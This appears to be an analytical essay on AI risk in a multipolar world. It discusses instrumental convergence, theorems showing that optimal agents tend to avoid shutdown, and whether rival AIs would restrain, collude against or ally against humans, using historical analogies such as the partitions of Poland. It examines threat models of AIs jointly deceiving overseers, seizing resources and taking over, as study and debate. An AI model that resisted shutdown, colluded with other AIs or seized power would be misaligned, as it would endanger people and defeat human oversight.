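Agents may also need an attribute for their own purposes. Suppose an agent's output equals the number of machines multiplied by the number of human technicians who maintain them, and the squares of the two numbers can add up to at most 100. The best plan then has 7.07 of each, so the agent keeps technicians without valuing them for their own sake. This lasts only until something else can do the work with fewer resources. Farmers kept many working horses until tractors replaced them. Even while the need lasts, it protects the technicians'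 ability to work but not necessarily anything else in their lives.

One hope is that AI systems trained on human writing will fill in what people forget to mention, but today's agents rarely supplied missing constraints in *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests them on tasks with missing or ambiguous information. When a constraint was missing, agents complied with it in only 4.7 per cent of runs. They finished the task but broke the constraint in 77.5 per cent, and broke it without finishing in the remaining 17.8 per cent. Compliance was 46.6 per cent when the constraint was ambiguous. When the goal was missing, 80 per cent of runs ended with the task unfinished and the constraints intact. Some of the missing constraints may have been hard to guess, and breaking an unstated rule is not the same as pushing a variable to an extreme.

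Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, one of which is to limit the robot's impact by making it leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If A, B, C and D start at 8, 2, 4 and 4, their total is 18. A robot that maximises A plus B without changing C or D sets A and B to 5.83 each, which raises the total to 19.66. Without the limit, the total would fall to 14.14. This remedy is difficult to apply because the robot has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

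With many agents, a limit on each one may also fail to limit their combined effect. If each of 1,000 agents is allowed to lower D by 0.01, together they can lower it by 10, which is more than there was to begin with. An agent without a limit can also take whatever the others leave.

The other remedy is for people to revise the goal at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. At each review, they choose the attributes that currently matter most to them relative to the resources they use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves people's lives, at least until the attributes matter about equally. The proof holds only if the robot does not waste resources and does not change the world too quickly for people to react. If the robot might waste resources, people can rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately. The robot must also not interfere with the revisions.

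Combining the two remedies works best. Starting again from 8, 2, 4 and 4, people first give the robot a goal that covers only A and B, and it brings both to 5.83. They then give it a goal that covers A and C, and it brings both to 5. With a third goal that covers B and D, it brings those to 5 as well. All four are now at 5, the best possible outcome, although no goal covered more than two of them. But in a multipolar world, people would have to be able to revise the goals of every agent powerful enough to use up what they care about.

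Adding the missing attributes to the goal may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up the criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model considers only goals that leave attributes out entirely. It shows that a goal can be catastrophic even if it depends on every attribute. In a simpler example, an AI controls two railway switches that have four combined positions. The AI's values match people's for three of them, but it gives the highest score to the fourth, in which the trains crash, so a perfect optimiser will choose the crash. This shows that a nearly correct goal can be disastrous, but not how often training would produce one.

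Cross and colleagues suggest limiting how hard an AI optimises. One design, the *quantilizer*, picks an action from a top fraction of those available, such as the best tenth, instead of insisting on the single best one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion about capability. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, and that specifying a safe goal would take an impractically large amount of information. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. In their example, a coding agent at an electricity company would need considerable skill just to get a change accepted, let alone bring down the grid.

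Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable. That is encouraging for a single developer who can choose the limit. With many developers, each would have to accept a limit, and one that allowed more capability than the rest might gain an advantage.

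## Why agents with different goals want the same resources

Energy, money and space, like greater capability, help an agent achieve almost any goal, so agents can come into conflict over them even when their goals are compatible. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube. But if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two people are probably at odds.

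Energy is an *instrumental goal* for both the painter and the cutter, meaning that they want it because it helps them reach other goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that painting everything takes 60 units of energy and cutting everything into cubes takes 70. A supply of 100 units is too small to finish both projects, but 150 is enough. If people nearby also use 30 units to heat their homes, total demand rises to 160, and someone has to give up 10 units. If neither the painter nor the cutter cares about the people, both would rather take the 10 units from them than give up any of their own.

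The painter and the cutter want unrelated things, but their demands on the shared supply add up instead of cancelling.

Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some instrumental goals make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals (things it wants for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This pattern is usually called *instrumental convergence*. The usual list of such goals includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals from being altered, and gaining resources, information and intelligence. For example, an AI that makes steel and an AI that proves theorems both need electricity, machinery, money, and security against anyone who might switch them off. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) credits the general form of this idea mainly to Bostrom's paper and a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro.

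How much an agent needs depends on its goal. A robot that fetches coffee has a reason to stay in working order, since it can't fetch coffee if it breaks. But *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that the robot's survival is useful only until the coffee arrives, whereas an agent with a broad goal would have instrumental goals on a much larger scale and over a much longer time.

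### What the theorems on power prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into mathematics. Their agent moves among a finite number of states of the world, always knows which state it is in, and receives a reward that depends on the state. It acts optimally, which means that it follows a plan with the highest possible total reward. The *power* of a state s is how well the agent can do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

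Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts after one step of delay. The fraction at the front keeps power on the same scale as a single reward.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off has only one state ahead of it, with an average reward of 1/2, so its power is 1/2. If the agent can settle in either of two states, it can pick the better one, which has an average reward of 2/3. With nine states to choose from, all one step away, its power is 9/10.

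The main theorems concern which actions are best for most goals, and the proofs work by swapping rewards between states. For example, suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to one room and the right path leads to two. The agent cannot come back and cares only about its long-run average reward, so it will settle in the room with the highest reward it can reach. If a goal makes left the best choice, swapping the left room's reward with that of a room on the right produces a goal that makes right the best choice. So for every goal that favors left, there is at least one that favors right. If the three rewards are all different, four of the six possible arrangements favor right.

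The same counting applies to shutdown. If an agent could settle in any of 999 states other than being off, only one in 1,000 arrangements of the rewards gives being off the highest reward. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown.

These proofs cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will also accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking disempowers other agents. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extend the results to agents that do not act optimally or cannot see the whole state of the world.

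Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems fall well short of showing that AI will disempower people. An agent that would benefit from power won't necessarily pursue it, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

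This is a good objection to anyone who predicts catastrophe just because power is useful. It is weaker against critics of a multipolar world, because an AI with several concerns would hold back for people's sake only if one of those concerns involved people.

Thorstad also objects to predicting what an agent will do by counting the goals that favor each action. If designers replaced the single off state with a huge network of harmless states, where the agent could only count sheep and never leave, the same reasoning would imply that most goals favor entering the network. But if a sensible agent would treat counting sheep as much the same as being off, the number of states is not much help in predicting what it will do.

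We also cannot infer from the number of possible goals which ones training will produce. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the road, but it does not follow that someone who helps her could easily have ended up with a criminal's values. Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They note that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

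Tarsney defends a more limited version of the claim. He assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but not that they want anything in particular, and finds that power is instrumentally useful to such agents in general. He also proves that nobody can rank all of an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, we may be unable to say whether a copper mine or a research library gives an agent more power until we know its goals.

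Tarsney thinks the claim predicts behaviour better when agents have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Defenders of a multipolar world can reasonably cite this, since no single agent in such a world can dominate the rest. But an agent with no chance of dominating the others can still want more resources, such as electricity.

### Two agents in a maze

Turner's main theorems do not model several agents with goals of their own. *Instrumental convergence*, a forum post by Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), reports simulations with two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent first learns the best way to move around a maze of 31 cells, separately for each of many randomly chosen goals. The experimenters then fix its behaviour, and the AI agent learns its best response, using random goals unrelated to the human's. This order represents an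 AI that learns so much faster than people that their behaviour seems fixed by comparison.

The experimenters then calculated each agent's power for all 961 combinations of positions. Although the goals were unrelated, positions that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less. The human agent had the least power when the AI was at a junction where it could take several routes. On a smaller grid of nine cells, the correlation between the two agents' power was about −0.5.

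At first the agents could pass through each other. When Harris stopped them from occupying the same cell, the effect on their conflict depended on how far ahead they looked. Short-sighted agents both had less power when they were next to each other, so they shared an interest in staying apart, and the conflict became milder. With far-sighted agents the conflict became worse, because the AI had the most power where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared quite abruptly as the agents became more far-sighted.

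Harris describes the results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. The design also builds in some of the conflict. Each agent's reward depends on where both agents stand, so when one moves, the other's rewards change. When the agents can pass through each other, this is the only way they interact. An AI indifferent to where the human stood would gain nothing from trapping them unless they were in its way. The simulations show that agents with unrelated goals can come into conflict, but they are weak evidence about indifferent agents that compete for energy or land.

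### How much agents would want

The goals in the red-and-cubes example cover everything in the world. Grace uses the example to explain the argument for AI risk, but in much of her essay she doubts that AI systems would have goals like these or pursue them so thoroughly.

She would like some good romance, for example, and taking over the universe would probably help, but it would be so difficult and expensive that it is not worth considering. She thinks the same may be true of many AI goals. An AI that tries to increase Amazon's market share, broadly within the law, might get people to buy far too much without murder ever looking like its best strategy. Goals may also be short-term. Someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources to improve their chess. People rarely have goals for a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason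 to train AIs that do.

Grace also doubts that useful systems have to pursue their goals relentlessly. An ordinary thermostat turns the heating on and off, while a system that pursued the same target temperature relentlessly might renovate the house, pay for research and build a mining empire. Customers would want something in between, and if relentless systems tend to cause damage, companies have a commercial reason to avoid them. But Grace expects market pressures to produce systems somewhat more relentless than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on other people. This concession is significant in a world of many agents, where small harms to outsiders can add up.

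Heylighen (2026) goes further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that instrumental convergence does not apply to language models at all. In his view, they have no drive of their own to survive or compete, because they get their goals from users' prompts and absorb human values from their training text. He also argues that no computer could carry out a plan to remove every obstacle to a goal. An AI making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and countless other things, and how its remedies might interfere with one another.

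An agent can find spare resources useful without listing every obstacle it might face. Businesses, for example, keep cash in reserve because they cannot foresee everything that might go wrong. Tarsney notes that a language model can be part of a larger system that plans and acts on a user's objective. If achieving that objective takes electricity and money, the system has a reason to acquire them, whether or not the model has drives of its own.

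To conclude that people are in danger, critics must show two things besides the usefulness of resources. First, at least some powerful agents must have goals for which more resources remain worthwhile, or there must be enough agents with modest goals for their combined demand to become very large. Second, those agents must find it easier to take resources from people than to get them elsewhere. Defenders who rely on modest goals need almost all powerful agents to have such goals, and the number of agents to grow slowly enough that total demand does not reach the resources people live on. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see why anyone would consider it overwhelmingly likely.

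### Why human societies keep people alive

Human societies keep most of their members alive even though those members have conflicting goals. Why would a society of AIs be more dangerous to people?

Grace raises a similar objection about corporations. They pursue goals that do not match people's, they seek power, and they can do far more than any individual, but people do not generally regard them as a threat to human existence. She suggests this may be because corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent. The same fact helps explain why human societies are relatively safe for people.

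All people need to eat, drink and breathe. Heylighen explains that a living thing must keep taking in resources such as food and oxygen, or it dies. A mine owner and a poet may want completely different things, but poisonous air would kill them both. Breathable air therefore matters to every human goal, at least as a means, unlike the unmentioned attributes that optimisation can sacrifice without anyone objecting.

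Each person also normally cares about at least one human life, their own, so even someone who cares about nobody else has a reason to resist being killed. People who share that reason can join forces. Institutions with little concern for people have also needed them. Kings needed soldiers and taxpayers, factories needed workers, and governments needed enough consent to prevent a revolt. Powerful groups have treated people much worse when they did not need them, as when settlers wanted land but not the labour of the people who lived on it.

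A population therefore tends to protect what all its members need. AI systems would all need electric power, chips and cooling, so even bitter rivals might agree not to attack power stations or chip factories. People would benefit from such an agreement because they also rely on electricity. But computers do not eat or breathe, so these common needs would not give AI systems a reason to keep farmland from being covered with solar panels or, if they could cool their own machines, to keep the climate comfortable for people.

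The history of other species is a useful test because people have needed most of them much less than they have needed one another. People clear land for farms, timber, houses, roads and mines. These uses have little in common, but they all take up land, and some species that depended on that land have died out. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on San Francisco's sand dunes, disappeared in the 1940s as the city spread over its habitat. The builders' different plans did not protect it, because houses and roads both covered the dunes.

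Many other species have survived. Some live where people have little reason to build, some are useful or appealing to people, and others, such as rats and pigeons, do well in cities. People living among AI systems would also start from a much stronger position than the butterfly, because they own the land, can see what is happening to it, and can bargain or fight over it.

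## Whether rival AIs would restrain one another, and whom that protects

The builders who covered San Francisco's dunes competed with one another, but none had a reason to stop a rival from building on the butterfly's habitat. People who hope rival AI systems will check one another expect that, unlike the builders, one AI will step in if another starts to harm people.

For that to happen, four things have to go right:

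1. A rival must notice the harmful act.
2. It must be able to stop the act, alone or with others.
3. It must gain by stopping it, by its own standards and after counting the cost.
4. It must act before the harm becomes irreversible.

Suppose a supermarket sells bad meat and a competitor finds out. The competitor can win customers by calling an inspector, and the meat is off the shelves within a day. Now suppose the supermarket saves money by dumping its waste in a river. The competitor could report this too, or it could dump its own waste in the river and save just as much. Either response keeps it level with its rival, but only reporting helps the people downstream. Reporting benefits the competitor mainly because inspectors and courts punish dumping on behalf of those people.

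An AI that comes under attack has an obvious reason to defend itself. When the victims are people and the rival AIs are indifferent to them, the rivals need some other reason to intervene, which makes the third step the weak one. A rival might depend on people as customers or workers, or benefit from a general rule, such as property law, that the harmful act undermines. The act might also make the offender dangerously strong, which is roughly the reason Wu gives for one AI to stop another. But a rival concerned only about the offender's strength would have no reason to object if the offender poisoned a river without growing stronger.

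More rivals make it more likely that at least one will intervene, but only if their reasons for intervening vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 19 rivals has a 90 per cent chance of noticing what another AI is doing, the same chance of being able to stop it and the same chance of being in time, but only a 10 per cent chance of gaining by stopping it. Each rival then has about a 7 per cent chance of intervening. If all these chances are independent, at least one rival intervenes 76 per cent of the time.

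However, whether a rival would gain from stopping the act probably depends on conditions that all the rivals share, such as whether AIs still need human workers. If there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them would gain and a 90 per cent chance that none would, at least one will intervene only about 10 per cent of the time, no matter how many rivals there are.

Each rival may also wait for another to stop the offender. Suppose stopping it takes 5 units of resources and is worth 3 units to each of ten rivals. The group would gain 25 units overall, but a rival that acted alone would lose 2.

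### Deterrence

In *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), a post on his blog Continuations, the investor Albert Wenger argues that many artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would deter one another. He is responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used the history of the atomic bomb to argue for a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Wenger draws the opposite conclusion from that history. He argues that mutually assured destruction prevented nuclear war, and that it was possible only because the bomb's secrets leaked to the Soviet Union, which made an attack by either power suicidal.

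An ASI that wanted to dominate would expect others to oppose it and perhaps destroy it. Wenger compares this to the *Three-Body Problem* novels, in which civilisations hide because more advanced ones might wipe them out. He expects ASIs to hide by not gathering enough resources to attract attention, even if none of them is aligned with people. He admits that many bad outcomes remain possible, including several ASIs joining forces against humanity, and finds a possible stable balance only "somewhat reassuring".

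An AI's bid for domination would threaten every other AI, so each would have its own reason to resist. Deterrence seems quite plausible in that case, but much less plausible for harms that threaten only people. American and Soviet nuclear weapons discouraged the two countries from attacking each other, but did not prevent the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. West Berlin was safer because the United States kept troops there and had staked its credibility on defending the city.

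Hiding also has mixed effects. An AI that keeps its holdings small takes less from people than one that grabs all it can, but AIs that conceal their activities are harder for rivals to watch, which weakens the first step. People cannot hide, because their cities and power stations are in plain view. Existing AIs might also all see people as a source of future competitors, since people can build new AIs.

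### Whether the rivals would combine

Rival AIs can be relied on to deter one another only if they do not collude. Drexler, who suggested in the 1980s that AI systems could control other AI systems, has more recently argued against the belief that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude. He considers a narrower case than a whole world of AIs, in which people question several systems they do not fully trust and the systems might join in deceiving them. He argues that collusion tends to get harder as the systems become more numerous and more diverse, and as their roles set them against one another, like those of an auditor and the company it audits. To refute the claim that collusion is inevitable, he needs to show only that some arrangements would prevent it.

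Whether adding more AI systems makes a plot less likely to succeed depends on how many of them must join. Suppose each system independently has a 90 per cent chance of joining. A plot that needs all of them succeeds 59 per cent of the time with 5 systems, 12 per cent with 20 and about 0.003 per cent with 100. But if a simple majority is enough, the plot succeeds 99 per cent of the time with 5 systems and almost always with 20. Drexler counts a plot's ability to survive defectors among the conditions that favor collusion. One of his critics cites *The Dictator's Handbook*, by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, on why authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small. In a larger circle, a rebel can more easily find enough partners for a coup.

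Drexler's argument is therefore strongest where people still hold power and need only a warning, because one honest answer can expose a lie. If a group of AIs is seizing a power grid, an AI that refuses to join has to defeat the others, because contradicting them would not stop the seizure.

Yudkowsky replied to Drexler that if 20 entities much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, it is hubris to imagine that people could get them to choose betrayal. He accepts that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would include a defector, but he sees making the defection benefit humanity as a separate problem. He could believe that fairly weak AIs would fail to cooperate, but he asks what people would do with them to prevent stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler's answer is to use them early to plan and build defences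 before any stronger system can act.

Drexler has the stronger argument about inevitability, and Yudkowsky himself does not expect anyone to produce a formal proof. But Yudkowsky's point about defectors is hard to answer. An AI might betray its partners to take their share of the spoils, but this would not help the people it helped to rob. Drexler's proposal also needs someone to choose the systems and assign their roles, and there may be nobody who can do this if the AIs have many different owners.

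In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs of the kind he expects could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity if something pointed them at that goal. He leaves aside whether they would want to. He sees no clear answer on whether AIs would find it easier to coordinate with one another than with people, but he thinks it reasonably likely if developers build them all by very similar methods. If he is right that AIs could defeat humanity, people could not make up for a failure of the AIs to restrain one another.

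The forum post *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* explains why AIs with no loyalty to each other might still ally. They could build a joint successor whose goal is a weighted sum of their own goals, and hand it all their resources. Each AI would get a reliable share without fighting for it. People could not join because, in the post's scenario, they have not learned how to specify their own values or check whether the successor holds them. Any of the AIs could help them, but it would then have to divide the gains with one more party.

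The successor's values would be a weighted sum of the founding AIs' values, so if none of them valued human survival, it would not either. The post acknowledges that each AI might try to rig the successor in its own favor, but predicts that superintelligent systems would handle this at least as well as countries that negotiate treaties. That may be too confident. Countries often fail to reach agreements because each doubts that the other will keep its word once it becomes stronger, and AIs whose abilities were changing quickly would have the same problem.

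The post's main argument, which doesn't depend on a merger, is that powerful parties usually negotiate with each other much more often, and with much better understanding, than they do with a weak one. In its example, two hostile industrial nations want to colonise the land of a pre-industrial tribe. The tribe offers to help one nation against the other in return for protection. The offer is sensible, but the two nations meet many times before the tribe can negotiate again. Each uses the tribe's offer to bargain with the other, and in the end the rival nation makes a better offer.

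Weaker parties have sometimes benefited from such rivalries. The Iroquois kept considerable independence for decades by playing Britain and France against each other. Their position became much worse after Britain drove France out of most of North America in 1763, because they no longer had a second power to turn to.

Another forum post, *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, describes a possible coalition in which people and all but one of the AIs join against the remaining AI. The coalition would then have to choose its next target, and because AIs would be gaining power much faster than people, people would eventually be more of a liability than an asset to their own side.

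For example, suppose three AIs have 30, 25 and 25 units of power, people have 20, and a coalition needs more than half the total to win. The two smaller AIs have exactly half, so they need people's help to beat the largest. If each AI's power then grows tenfold while people's stays the same, the two smaller AIs have 500 of 820 units and can win without people. So can any other pair of AIs, and no AI can win with people as its only ally.

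The example is somewhat reassuring because people are not necessarily the best target. The coalition gains 30 units by robbing the largest AI and only 20 by robbing people, though people are in more danger if their resources are easier to take. The argument also assumes that no AI cares about people. The first commenter on the *Common-Sense Case* objects that partially aligned AIs would form a natural coalition around humanity, and that the misaligned ones would have to unite in response, as the Axis powers did against the Allies.

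### A designed ecosystem of rivals

Some researchers want developers to create this kind of rivalry on purpose. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, claim to prove that perfect alignment is impossible. They instead propose *agentic neurodivergence*, or building AI agents with different goals and ways of reasoning. One agent might aim for the best outcomes, another might follow rules, and others might seek truth or novelty. *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), a press release from the senior author's university, King's College London, describes agents that each share some human values and that compete and cooperate, "checking each other's extremes".

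On that description, the agents have a reason to protect people because they partly share human values, so the proposal relies on those shared values as well as on the agents restraining one another. The preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), has a looser definition that also admits agents with orthogonal goals, meaning goals unrelated to one another. An agent whose goal is unrelated to human welfare would not have that reason to protect people.

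The impossibility proof relies on the *halting problem*. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In their *Supplementary Information*, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs a program in the background. The agent's answers settle if the program stops and keep changing if it doesn't. A procedure that could always tell whether an agent's answers would settle could therefore also tell whether any program would stop, which Turing showed is impossible.

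This rules out a test that works for every possible agent, but not a proof about a particular one. Programmers can easily prove, for example, that a program which counts down from ten will stop. Settled behaviour is also different from good behaviour, since an agent might settle on something terrible or alternate for ever between two harmless answers.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They infer that a general AI will sometimes have to rely on rules of thumb or outside data, with unpredictable results. This is a reason to distrust guarantees of alignment, but it does not show that every advanced AI must be misaligned.

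The argument is also a problem for the proposed remedy. According to the supplement, the same proof shows that an AI's behaviour cannot be steered, yet the remedy depends on agents steering one another. If unpredictability means no one can guarantee that an AI is aligned, no one can guarantee that its rivals will restrain it either.

### What the debate experiment measured

To test their idea, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had two groups of language models debate ten ethical questions. The first group had models they class as proprietary, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok-2. It also included LLaMA, although anyone can download that model's weights. A human expert in AI ethics joined this group as a provocateur, instructed to question human-centred values. The second group had open models, two of which, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, acted as provocateurs, or *red agents*.

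The opening prompt told the models that they were discussing a global existential issue and could take radical or conventional approaches. One question asked for the most effective way to stop the exploitation of natural resources and animals, "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". Others were about more familiar disputes, such as basic income, euthanasia, factory farming and free speech. The models took turns, and the red agents joined 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the way through. A debate ended after 50 comments or 45 minutes, or earlier if the models began to repeat themselves. The analysis covers 1,029 comments.

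The main measure, the *opinion stability index*, scores each comment by how closely its meaning fits the recent discussion (40 per cent of the score) and how similar it is to the previous comment in complexity (30 per cent) and emotional tone (30 per cent). A drop below a threshold, which varies by topic between 0.3 and 0.7, counts as a change of opinion.

A model's stated opinion can therefore appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose a model writes a short, cheerful comment opposing factory farming, then a longer, neutral one that also opposes it. If meaning scores 0.9, complexity 0.5 and tone 0, the index is 0.51, which would count as a change of opinion if the threshold were 0.6.

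The analysis can then credit the change to a red agent if the two comments are close enough in time and meaning. In a debate of 50 comments, a comment directly after a red agent's scores about 0.8 for timing. The cut-off for the average of the timing and similarity scores is 0.6, so a similarity score of just over 0.4 is enough. Comments on the same question may often be that similar even if nobody has persuaded anybody.

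By these measures, the open models changed their opinions much more often than the proprietary ones. Their comments also fell into more than 12 clusters by meaning, compared with at most 5 for the proprietary models. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think this variety makes the group more resilient, because it is less likely to converge on a single harmful view. They add that if a proprietary model went wrong, it could be harder to correct because its opinions are harder to change.

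But the red agents argued for more extreme positions, and two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with them. A model that other agents can easily influence is easier to corrupt, even if it may also be easier to correct. The reported results concern provocateurs, not agents trying to correct a harmful one. The comparison between the groups is also uneven, since one faced a single human provocateur and the other faced two AI ones.

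Several open models objected to TinyLlama's extreme proposals, which included AI-driven government to enforce ecological balance. This is some evidence of the first step in checking another agent, but objecting in a debate carries no risk. The methods section describes a simulated environment with resources, shared tasks and the potential for conflict, but the results cover only what the models wrote. They show changes in stated opinion and do not show one agent restraining another's actions.

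### All of them or any of them

The preprint and the supplement also make a mathematical argument for diversity. If the agents are independent and have orthogonal goals, the probability that all of them adopt harmful behaviour falls exponentially as their number grows. This is correct, because if each agent has a probability p of being harmful, the probability that all n are harmful is pⁿ. But the probability that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises with n. The table assumes that p is 5 per cent.

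| Number of agents | Chance that all are harmful | Chance that at least one is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | about 1 in 3 million | 23% |
| 20 | about 1 in 10²⁶ | 64% |
| 100 | about 1 in 10¹³⁰ | 99.4% |

If a single harmless agent can prevent disaster, the relevant figure is the chance that all the agents are harmful. For example, if people ask 20 systems whether a new drug is safe and will withdraw it after one credible warning, they are in serious danger only if every system lies. The chance that at least one agent is harmful matters instead when a single agent can do irreversible damage before anyone stops it, for instance by releasing an engineered virus.

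Many dangers fall between these two cases. If the harmful agents succeed only when they outnumber the rest, their chance of success with 20 agents is about 1 in 2 billion. This is by far the best case for having many rivals, but it assumes that all the other agents will resist. An indifferent agent might not harm anyone or defend anyone. If 2 of the 20 are harmful and the other 18 are bystanders, the harmful ones do not need a majority.

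All these figures also assume that whether one agent is harmful is independent of whether the others are. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in shared training methods makes every agent harmful, the chance that all are harmful is at least 1 per cent, however many agents there are. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest that shared biases in training data may explain why the proprietary models in their experiment behaved so similarly.

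### How rival states have treated weaker ones

States have dealt with powerful rivals for centuries without a government above them. According to balance-of-power theory, they tend to combine against any state that threatens to dominate the rest. The theory concerns what preserves the balance, which may or may not require a weaker state to remain independent.

Poland is the best-known case in which rivalry among stronger powers did not protect a weaker state. In the early 1770s, Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and its gains alarmed Austria. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which Russia, Prussia and Austria would all take land from Poland. In 1772 they took nearly a third of its territory. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 the three powers divided what was left. Poland did not become independent again until 1918.

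Hans Morgenthau, a theorist of international relations, explained the partitions of Poland in *Politics Among Nations* (1948) as a way to preserve the balance of power. If one of the three powers had taken Polish land alone, it would have upset the balance, so they divided the land so that their relative power stayed roughly the same. Each power could see what the others were doing and had an army that could have opposed them, but each gained more by taking a share than by defending Poland.

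An alliance with one of the rivals did not save Poland either. Poland and Prussia signed a defensive alliance in 1790, but Prussia refused to help when Russia invaded in 1792, and it joined in the second partition the following year.

The same reasoning could apply to AIs. Suppose three AIs have 100 units of resources each, people have 30, and one AI is about to take all 30. The other two do not want to fall behind. They could use 2 units each to make it leave people alone, which would leave them with 98 each. Or they could demand equal shares, which would leave all three AIs with 110 each and people with nothing. Both responses prevent the first AI from pulling ahead, but the other two end up with 12 more units each if they divide people's resources. People would be safer if they could resist. If their resistance reduced each AI's resources by 15 units, a division would leave each AI with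 95, and the other two would do better to protect people.

Rivalry has also kept small states independent, and Morgenthau gives Belgium as an example. In 1839 the great powers of Europe guaranteed its independence and neutrality. Britain had an interest in upholding the guarantee because it did not want another great power to control the coast across the Channel. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain made a treaty with each, promising to help defend Belgium if the other invaded, and both armies stayed out.

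Britain was better off with Belgium independent than divided, because a share of Belgian land would not have protected Britain from a rival that held the rest of the coast. For rivalry among AIs to protect people in the same way, at least one powerful AI would have to lose something if people disappeared that a share of their resources could not replace.

Belgium may have been luckier than most states that lie between two rivals. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied states since 1816 and found that those in this position were especially likely to lose their independence by force. Each rival fears that the other will seize the land first, so even a rival that would prefer to leave the state alone has a reason to attack.

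When Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, Britain went to war, as it was supposed to under its guarantee of Belgian neutrality. German troops still occupied most of the country for four years. Belgium regained its independence after the war, but humanity could not recover if one AI killed everyone before a rival AI intervened.

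## Whether property rights would protect people among AIs

Britain defended Belgium because it stood to lose something that a share of Belgian land could not replace. Some writers think AIs would have a similar reason to leave people alone, because all the AIs would depend on secure property and robbing people would make everyone's property less secure. If this is right, people could live safely among AIs that do not care about them.

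In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to move to. Most people would want a country that has a use for their skills, sells good things cheaply and limits theft and violence. They would care much less about how its citizens answer surveys on values. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, Hanson thinks the choice is more like choosing a country to retire in. People would have few skills to sell, but if the robots respected human property rights, he expects people's savings would buy "a comfortable if not central place" in a very rich world.

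He adds the important condition that the robots keep the peace with people through the same law they use among themselves. A retiree abroad is safe partly because the same courts protect her house and the judge's.

The forum post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that shared values would be far better than trade. It contrasts trading with the world economy with having a world economy that wants above all to please you. This is a fair point about the best case, but Hanson's proposal would still be useful if nobody knew how to make AIs want that.

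### Why an indifferent AI might respect property

Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, develops the idea in *The case for AI property rights*. He proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be able to earn wages and own things, and argues that they would then have a reason not to rob people:

1. A complex economy needs secure property, because few will work or invest if someone may take the results.
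2. Property is secure only while owners expect one another to respect it. Like driving on the left, it is a convention that each driver follows because the others do.
3. If AIs seized everything people own, they would show that an owner can lose everything once it is weak or no longer useful.
4. Newer models will overtake most AIs eventually, so each AI would have to worry about being next. Even an AI that felt safe could suffer if its suppliers and workers stopped investing.
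5. An AI that wants only paperclips may therefore get more of them by working and buying them than by joining a robbery.

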